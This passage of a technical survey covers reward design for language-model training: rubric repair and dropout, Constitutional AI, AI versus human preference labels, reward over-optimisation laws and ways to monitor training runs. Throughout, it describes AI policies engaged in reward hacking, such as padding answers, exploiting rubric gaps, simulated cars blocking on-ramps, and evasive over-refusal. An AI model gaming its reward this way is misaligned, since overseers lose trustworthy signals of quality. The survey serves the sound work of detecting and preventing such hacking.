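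Using a stronger model can improve accuracy more than repairing the rubrics. On JudgeBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash's unrepaired rubrics were right 83.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's repaired rubrics.

The repaired rubrics also produced better policies, with the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though many margins were small. Qwen2.5 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best alternative. This gain after adjusting for length is the main evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking, but it is indirect because the study did not track whether the policies exploited the rubrics during training. The models that confirm defects can also be wrong, in which case the repair adds a bad criterion.

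### Rubrics for questions that the evidence cannot answer

Some questions call for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, and the honest response is to explain why. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 such tasks to test whether rubrics written by models reward honesty. One task requires a definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based only on documents that report no prevention trials and give no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet offered full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as though the lack of trials proved that ivermectin had no effect. Under this rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

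In a test by Qin and colleagues, one model writes a rubric for each task and Claude Opus 5 writes an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric fails if this answer scores at least as high as an honest one and a checker finds that the answer makes claims the evidence doesn't support. Across 150 tasks, failure rates for rubrics from eleven models ranged from 8% (Claude Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4 mini). On 45 difficult tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the researchers' own notes about what the evidence supports never failed on these tasks. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence also helped, but Opus 5's rubrics still failed on 22% of the difficult tasks.

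The failure rate depends heavily on the checker. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, it was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked the claims, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is harsher than training in one respect, because the attacker can read the rubric, whereas a policy normally has to find the rubric's gaps by trial and error, although it gets many thousands of tries.

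### Changing the criteria during training

Like early preference labels, criteria written before training may not cover what the policy does later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that compares pairs of answers throughout training and adds criteria for errors or good qualities that the original rubric missed. For example, a new criterion could penalise padding once it appears. The largest gain over training on fixed, human-written rubrics was 8 percentage points, on tests that included AlpacaEval and GPQA. However, the method doesn't make a weak judge more accurate, and the comparisons used to produce new criteria can themselves be biased.

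*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer resources by keeping the same rubric and randomly leaving out some of its criteria at each training step, for example five out of ten. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, it earns credit for "well organised" only when that criterion is included. On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours, but it makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of such tricks.

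This team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as judge, and tested them on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
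| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average than using the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what matters. Each setting had only one run, so the one-point differences in medicine are weak evidence, but the gain in science is much larger.

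Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all cover clear language and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups raises this to 50%, and it improved the results further.

Both judges marked answers against the benchmarks' own rubrics, so these results can't show whether the answers got worse in ways those rubrics don't cover. In medicine, the best scores in the table barely differ, which suggests a simpler alternative to dropout. A designer who can have a stronger judge grade a sample of answers every few dozen steps could train on the full rubric and keep the version of the model that this judge scores highest. Dropout is more useful when nobody can check that often, and it adds no judge calls.

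## Deciding how much human feedback to keep

Models can now write rubrics, apply them and repair them, which leaves the designer to decide what people should still do. RLHF has five stages, and a language model can take over much of the work at each one:

| Stage | What a language model can do | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to compare | Write prompts and answers, or pick out uncertain pairs | The task, and usually the first prompts |
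| Labelling | Compare or score the answers | Instructions or principles, and sometimes example labels |
| Fitting | Write the assessments from which a generative judge learns | Often, the preference labels that those assessments must match |
| Training the policy | Write example answers to imitate, or score new answers directly | The choice of starting model and the decision to stop |
| Auditing | Compare the trained policy with the old one | A sample of independent judgements |

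The right-hand column leaves out the large human contribution to the judges' training. Most judges learned from text that people wrote, and many also learned from people's preference labels. A team that replaces its raters with such a model is partly reusing judgements that another team paid for.

Human labels can also lose influence at the fitting stage. In *RightDiff* (2026), a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an evaluation of each preference pair, and the team kept only the examples where its verdict matched the existing label. This removes many bad evaluations, but it also discards the most informative pairs, where the label was right and the model was wrong.

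### Constitutional AI

The first large experiment with AI labels guided by written principles came from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. Their team at Anthropic had already trained an assistant on human labels, and it often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that" because raters had rewarded them. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. The procedure was as follows:

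1. A model that RLHF had made helpful, but not harmless, answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.
2. The same model criticised each answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and then rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt.
3. A pretrained model learned to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. That model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one, again according to a random principle.
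5. A reward model learned from these labels together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the policy trained on its scores.

The method therefore used many human labels of helpfulness but none of harm. When the team had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing, they used the helpful RLHF model to give the feedback, so human preferences had shaped that feedback too.

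Written reasoning also made the judge overconfident. It usually gave one answer a probability near 100%, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to only 0.41.

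Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels of harm. The new assistants were also almost never evasive. But the raters in this test were told to prefer answers that were not evasive, while the human training labels were collected before raters got that instruction. Some of the advantage therefore came from better instructions, not from the source of the labels. AI labels still have a practical strength, because a team that changes its mind about evasiveness can rewrite a principle and relabel everything by machine.

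Too much training with this method made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### RLAIF against RLHF

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the usual name for RLHF with AI labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested the two directly. For each task they trained two reward models on the same kind of data, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then trained a small PaLM 2 policy on each, and people judged the answers:

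| Task and measure | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. Raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to RLHF's 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, so there was no clear difference on either task.

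Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of a label at 2023 prices. A GPT-4 label cost about $0.06 for two queries, one for each order of the summaries, while a label from a person who had to read 304 words cost about $0.67. At these rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people, excluding the cost of training raters or setting up the judge.

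PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78% of summary comparisons, and people agreed with one another on 73–77% of comparisons in the same dataset. These figures don't quite show that the model is as reliable as a person, because it was tested only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

Agreement with human labels was also a poor guide to how the final policy would perform. On harmlessness, the AI labels matched the human ones only about 70% of the time, yet training on the AI labels produced a less harmful policy than training on the human ones. Some of the disagreements may have been mistakes by the human raters.

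I think this is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for ordinary summaries and conversation, where most readers can recognise a good answer. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for specialist work. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

### When imitation works as well

AI labels can also look more useful than they are if nobody compares them with a simpler use of the same model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined a common procedure in which a model first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then learns from GPT-4's preferences. The second step raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of the models they tested.

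But GPT-4 writes better answers than GPT-3.5, so they also trained models only to imitate GPT-4's answers, without using preferences. These models did at least as well as those trained with feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The same was true with Claude in place of GPT-4. The result is more convincing because the model that supplied the preferences also graded the test, which should have favoured the models trained on those preferences.

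Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem. A weak student's answers mostly rank around the 40th percentile, and a teacher's around the 80th. Comparing the student's answers with one another identifies the best of a poor set, while imitating the teacher moves the student directly to the teacher's level.

A designer who has access to a much stronger model should therefore try imitating its answers first. This is not an option when the policy is already as good as any available teacher. The experiments also used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so the policy could not get feedback on the better answers it might write as it improved.

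The result also doesn't mean that human labels are unnecessary. People often find it tiring to write a detailed answer but easy to recognise one, so their preferences can teach a model to do better than their own examples. For a language model, judging can take more compute than writing, because it has to read two answers first.

### Testing the argument for AI labels

The general argument for AI labels has three premises: the LLM judge has learned what people want, its labels reflect what it has learned, and its errors average out over many labels.

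The evidence that language models absorb human preferences from their training text is fairly strong on familiar tasks. PaLM 2 had been trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning, and its labels worked as well as people's. The premise is weaker for things the training text rarely covers, such as one company's house style.

Whether the labels reflect this knowledge depends on the model and how it is prompted. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people 78% of the time, while the smallest version agreed 63% of the time. When the smallest version's choice depended on the order of the summaries, it usually picked the second. Asking PaLM 2 Large for reasoning helped slightly, but giving it eight worked examples lowered agreement to 70%. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports higher agreement on these three tasks when the model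 scored each answer separately than when it compared them, the opposite of what several studies found elsewhere. Accuracy also varied by subject in *DualEval* (2026), where a public reward model predicted the human winner in 71% of maths comparisons but only 57% of coding comparisons, and a proprietary one did so in 88% and 74%.

The claim that errors average out is true only of some errors. Suppose that one judge makes a random mistake on 20% of labels, independently each time. Another judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is the better one in 80% of pairs. Both judges are right 80% of the time, but asking again helps only with the first:

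| Labels per pair, with a majority vote | Random errors | Always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% right | 80% right |
| 3 | 90% right | 80% right |
| 5 | 94% right | 80% right |
| 11 | 99% right | 80% right |

A reward model gets a similar benefit without repeated labels, because it averages over many similar pairs. If the judge's errors are random, the better answer wins 80% of the labels, so the fitted reward difference is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the model ranks the two answers correctly. If the errors instead come from the judge's preference for longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then lengthens its answers to the point where extra length no longer improves them, and there the judge is right much less than 80% of the time.

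LLM judges make some errors that averaging removes and some that it doesn't. DeepSeek-GRM became more accurate with 32 samples, so some of its mistakes averaged out. But when Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples of PaLM 2's reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The randomness may have made the reasoning worse. The stronger evidence for errors that don't average out is that 16 samples did no better than 4, because independent errors should have continued to cancel out.

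### Correcting a bias with a few human labels

A defender of AI labels can reply that a small human-labelled set is enough to find a bias and remove it. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 80% of 400 pairs and people pick it in 55%. The judge almost certainly has a length bias, because the margin of error on the 55% is only about 5 points. The designer could then subtract a term for length from the reward and check whether the corrected reward's choices are closer to people's.

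Lee and colleagues used a related correction on their human ratings. They fitted a curve that predicted the chance of winning from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, and used its prediction for equal lengths. The trained policies' summaries averaged more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model's, and the correction reduced the win rates by 12 points. They acknowledge that the correction works only if the curve describes the effect of length correctly. A longer summary may also be better because it covers more, in which case the correction removes part of a real advantage.

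This reply works well for a bias that somebody has measured. Correcting for length does not remove a preference for confident wording, and a correction measured on the policy's early answers may be wrong for its later ones. People can also share the bias or have a different one, as the raters who rewarded evasive answers did.

### Sending the hard comparisons to people

Mixing human and AI labels has limited value. When Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds of label for summaries, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, versus 74% with human labels alone. Choosing which pairs people label seems to matter more.

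Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. They kept labels with strong agreement, reversed those with strong disagreement, much as ROVED does, and sent people the pairs just above the reversal point. They repeated the process for several rounds, duplicating the human labels so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh them.

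With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, agreement with held-out human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. At Lee and colleagues' prices, labelling 100,000 pairs would cost about $10,000 if people labelled 6% of them, compared with $67,000 if people labelled them all.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their answers to the starting model's:

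| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

After five rounds without human labels, agreement was still about 75%, so the system could not correct GPT-4o's errors by itself. Human labels also barely helped when the team removed the extra copies and included doubtful AI labels. Agreement on the conversations reached only 75.8% in that test, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

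I expect smaller gains in practice. Agreement near 90% is surprisingly high for summaries. Raters agree with one another only 73–77% of the time, and Lee and colleagues' reward model reached 79% with human labels alone. The labels in this test were probably more consistent than those of ordinary raters. The labels also came from existing datasets, and a model judged the final policies.

The selection rule can also miss errors that GPT-4o and the reward model share. If GPT-4o consistently favours long answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and the two agree strongly on pairs they both get wrong. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A designer could reserve perhaps a fifth of the human budget for random pairs, which would reveal such errors.

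Routing also works for fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that the benefit depends on people and models making different mistakes.

A model can instead help the person who labels. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports significant gains when people evaluating summaries could read a model's criticisms. But Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who reads a persuasive explanation might always defer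 to the model; the designer would then be paying people for labels the model could have produced alone.

### Whose preferences the labels express

An AI label reflects both the judge's training and the instructions in its prompt. In Constitutional AI, a few researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they wanted a wider group of stakeholders to revise them. People can at least read and dispute sixteen written principles, whereas nobody can work out the values behind tens of thousands of human labels by reading them.

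Human labels can hide disagreement too. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four labels for each comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. To imitate normal practice, it trains on one randomly chosen label and tests against the majority vote. Both choices treat a split vote as though it had one right answer. According to a 2025 talk at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, raters often disagree because they hold different views rather than because someone made a mistake.

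A policy can lose a split in people's preferences even when the labels preserve it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If both answers start out equally likely and the drift penalty has β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds by exp(0.41/0.1), so it gives the blunt answer about 58 times as often as the gentle one. The 40% almost never get the answer they prefer, whether the labels came from people or from a model that predicted people perfectly. A designer can let the answer depend on the user, for example after a short interview, or decide openly that one answer should apply to everyone.

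The judge may also know less than the policy. Bai and colleagues say their approach depends on the supervisor's ability keeping pace with the policy's. The judge doesn't always have to be more capable than the policy, since judging an answer can be easier than writing one. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same small model served as judge and starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy's helpful answers 66% of the time. But self-rewarding did not help Yuan and colleagues' model with maths. If a judge cannot detect an error, more of its labels will repeat the mistake. Ordinary human raters have the same problem with answers beyond their knowledge, so the remedy is an expert, better evidence or an exact check.

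### Where human labels are worth the most

Some tasks need neither kind of label because a program can test the answer, as it can for much code. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) notes that the signal from such tests usually contains little noise. For other tasks, a designer with a limited budget gets the most from human feedback in four places.

On a new task, a few hundred human labels collected before training can show whether the judge's ratings match what users want. If they don't, the solution may be a better prompt rather than more labels. Human reward also remains practical when there are few episodes, as in RoboReward's real-robot tests.

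When values are disputed, people should write or approve the principles, and they should include people the policy will affect. Collecting labels from several people for each comparison shows where they disagree, and written comments can help explain why.

Rare harms need human attention because a judge can miss many of them and still agree with people on most answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers contain dangerous advice, a judge that misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 20 safe answers still agrees with people 97% of the time. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly warns that overall agreement on 105 automated labels, checked by one person, did not establish that the judge could identify every type of response. People should therefore check plenty of answers from each important category, including some that the judge passed as safe, since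 those include the dangerous answers it missed.

Audits need labels that played no part in training, and they should compare people's judgments with the AI labels. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people checked a sample of AI-labelled pairs, and their agreement with each other was 0.71 to 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score does not measure how often they agreed with the AI labels.

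Even when people and models favour the same policy, they may disagree about how much better it is. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy's answer in 63.3% of cases and the original's in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and saw a tie in 40.6%. A team that asked only models would have overestimated how often people notice the improvement. An audit comparing model judges with people should use answers from the latest policy, because agreement on older answers doesn't measure agreement on the new ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about its fixed pairs of stories.

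## Testing a learned reward before and during training

An audit of the finished policy comes after the designer has paid for the whole training run. Cheaper tests can catch many faults earlier. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* sorts the evidence for a reward into five levels, which amount to five questions. Here they are for the cup task:

| Question | A test | What can still be wrong after a pass |
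|---|---|---|
| Can the training program read the output? | Check that the reward code uses only variables that exist, or that the judge's reply contains a valid score | The code may crash on a real state |
| Does it run safely? | Run it on thousands of recorded states, including final ones, and look for errors, infinite values and missing images | A stable number may measure the wrong thing |
| Does it rise with real progress? | Check that it ranks failed, partly successful and successful episodes correctly | The policy may reach states that the recordings lack |
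| Does a policy trained on it behave well? | Train a policy, watch videos of it, and measure success separately | Longer training may find a new loophole |
| Can anyone guarantee a property? | Prove, for example, that a shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged | The main reward may be wrong |

A learned reward can pass a later question and still fail an earlier one. For example, a shaping term may come with a proof but guide the robot arm towards the wrong shelf.

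The second test should also check the scale of the reward terms. Recording each term's total over an episode quickly reveals faults like the one in the first cup example, where the reward for holding the cup outweighed the reward for shelving it.

For the third test, it helps to change one fact at a time. The reward should rise when the hand lets go of the cup on the shelf, and stay about the same when only the background or lighting changes. If the true reward is known, as in many simulations, the designer can also compare the learned reward with it without training a policy. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a measure for this, EPIC, which removes differences due to shaping and then calculates how strongly the two rewards correlate. A small EPIC distance limits how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward can be than one trained on the true reward.

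The fourth test needs a person to watch the agent's behaviour as well as the success rate, because Motif's hallucinating agents passed the environment's success check.

### How many failures to check

If a judge only marks success or failure, the most important number in the third test is usually its false positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 5%. The judge then handles each failed episode correctly with probability 0.95, and n failed episodes in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ:

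0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 when n ≥ 59

A designer who checks about 60 failed episodes and finds none wrongly rewarded can be 95% confident that the judge wrongly rewards fewer than 5% of failed episodes. If the check finds one mistake, the designer needs 93 episodes to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 episodes with no mistakes.

All 60 episodes must be failures, so a policy that succeeds 40% of the time has to run for about 100 episodes to produce them. The episodes must also be independent, so 60 frames from one episode don't count as 60 samples. The judge needs a separate test on successful episodes, because a judge that rejects everything has no false positives. Even a false-positive rate of 5% may be too high for a policy that rarely succeeds, since rewards for failures can then outnumber rewards for successes.

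A random sample can also miss a rare loophole. If one failed episode in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, a random sample of 60 failed episodes will miss it 94% of the time. But if a system generates 1,000 such episodes and keeps the one with the highest reward, at least one will contain the trick 63% of the time. Training similarly makes highly rewarded behaviour more common, so a mistake that hardly affects offline accuracy can come to dominate what the policy does.

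### How far to optimise

Pan and colleagues point out that as training changes a policy, its reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones it was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised answers against each proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

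They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score follows these curves:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial rise, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls the score back down. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For illustration, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers:

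| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these constants, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four, although the proxy's score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

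The constants differ between the two methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain from reinforcement learning would peak at 1.36, when d = 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4). Reinforcement learning generally needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is little help in setting a limit for the other.

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

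Later work has found similar curves with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. Their theory gives an upper limit:

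gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If the number of comparisons sets the tighter limit, allowing more drift cannot raise that limit and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing by only about 2.3 for ten times as many.

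The same pattern held when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and their gold model's scores, like those of Gao and colleagues' model, may differ from human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* links higher peak scores to larger judges and larger policies, but it used the same model to measure the scores and to choose which version of each policy to count.

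### When a good proxy stops being one

A proxy reward can look sensible before training and still make the policy worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that a starting policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy.

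One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data from ordinary driving could not show that the correlation would fail.

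The same thing happened in four other environments. The last three columns give the true reward, with higher being better:

| Environment | Proxy | Starting policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
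| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | A small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If r is the correlation under the starting policy, and both improvements are in standard deviations:

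true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the old policy's. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 2. If χ² is 6.25, the true reward must have improved by at least (2 − 0.6 × 2.5) / 0.8 = 0.625. If χ² is 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, so the policy may have become worse. A high correlation is therefore reassuring only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

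This also suggests penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its choice of actions. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For single chatbot answers, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The gains in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty for each environment, and a designer normally cannot measure the true reward.

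### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Benchmarks test a reward model on fixed examples, so they have the same weakness as any offline test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to *RewardBench*. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their results on these tests was 0.87.

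The benchmark was much less informative about training. When Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, the weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even when the reward model had a top score. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

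Two judges with similar benchmark scores can lead to opposite training results. In *R-Align* (2026), Qwen3 14B and the reasoning judge RRM-32B did about equally well on several benchmarks. Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3 kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

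Some of these surprises may occur because a reward model is vulnerable to a particular exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores rose during training mainly because it encouraged longer answers, whereas answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. Ordinary accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some mistakes hardly affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by the harm they are expected to do. This usually predicts training results better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

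Results are more encouraging in narrower settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models suit individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the performance of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do. *RoboReward*'s correlation of 0.83 came from saved versions of a single judge. Benchmarks can rule out weak reward models, and short training runs can then separate the remaining candidates.

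### Watching the run and knowing when to stop

During training, the reward is the least informative curve to watch, because it rises in both good and bad runs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also tracked response length and, every five steps, a reward model's score on prompts held out from training. Held-out prompts are useful, but a different judge should score the responses, because the training reward model would repeat its mistakes on new prompts.

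That judge should have different weaknesses, and ideally different information. For the cup, a scale under the shelf could confirm the cup's weight without relying on the camera the training judge uses. For text, the designer could use a model from another developer, with a differently worded prompt. In rubric-based training, the designer can also monitor Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and the warning signal from the policy's own probabilities.

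It is best to choose the stopping rule before training starts, when nobody is yet hoping that the next version will be better. For example:

1. Save the policy every 50 steps.
2. Have the independent judge compare each saved version with the starting policy on the same 300 held-out prompts.
3. Stop after three checks in a row without a new best score, and keep the best version instead of the last.
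4. Have people compare that version with the starting policy on 100 new prompts.

The last step needs new prompts because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. A hundred comparisons can detect only a large difference. If people prefer the new version in 60 of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result barely rules out a tie. The answers that the two judges disagree about most are also worth reading, since they are likely to include any exploit.

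If the policy has found an exploit, the designer can label examples of it, retrain the reward model and continue training. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the gold score by an extra β × d × log k. With the earlier constants (β = 0.5 and d = 2.7), two stages add 0.94 to the original gain of 1.36. Adding another 0.94 takes four stages in total. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, and it must eventually fail as the stages get shorter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

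A retrained reward model is a new objective, so it should go through the offline tests again, including tests for every exploit found so far. Any stored experience also needs its rewards recomputed with the retrained model, as in RL-VLM-F.

### Counting the whole cost

Claims that a language model makes reward design efficient often count only the final training run. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a fuller account:

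total cost = model calls + reward search + final policy training + human work

Suppose an automated method tests 20 candidate rewards for 10,000 steps each, then beats a hand-written reward after another 100,000 training steps. It has used 300,000 steps in total. A fair comparison would give the person who wrote the other reward the same 300,000 steps, including those spent testing and adjusting it. A study should report how much of each of the four resources it used, but need not convert them into money. On a physical robot, testing the discarded candidates also wears the hardware and requires supervision.

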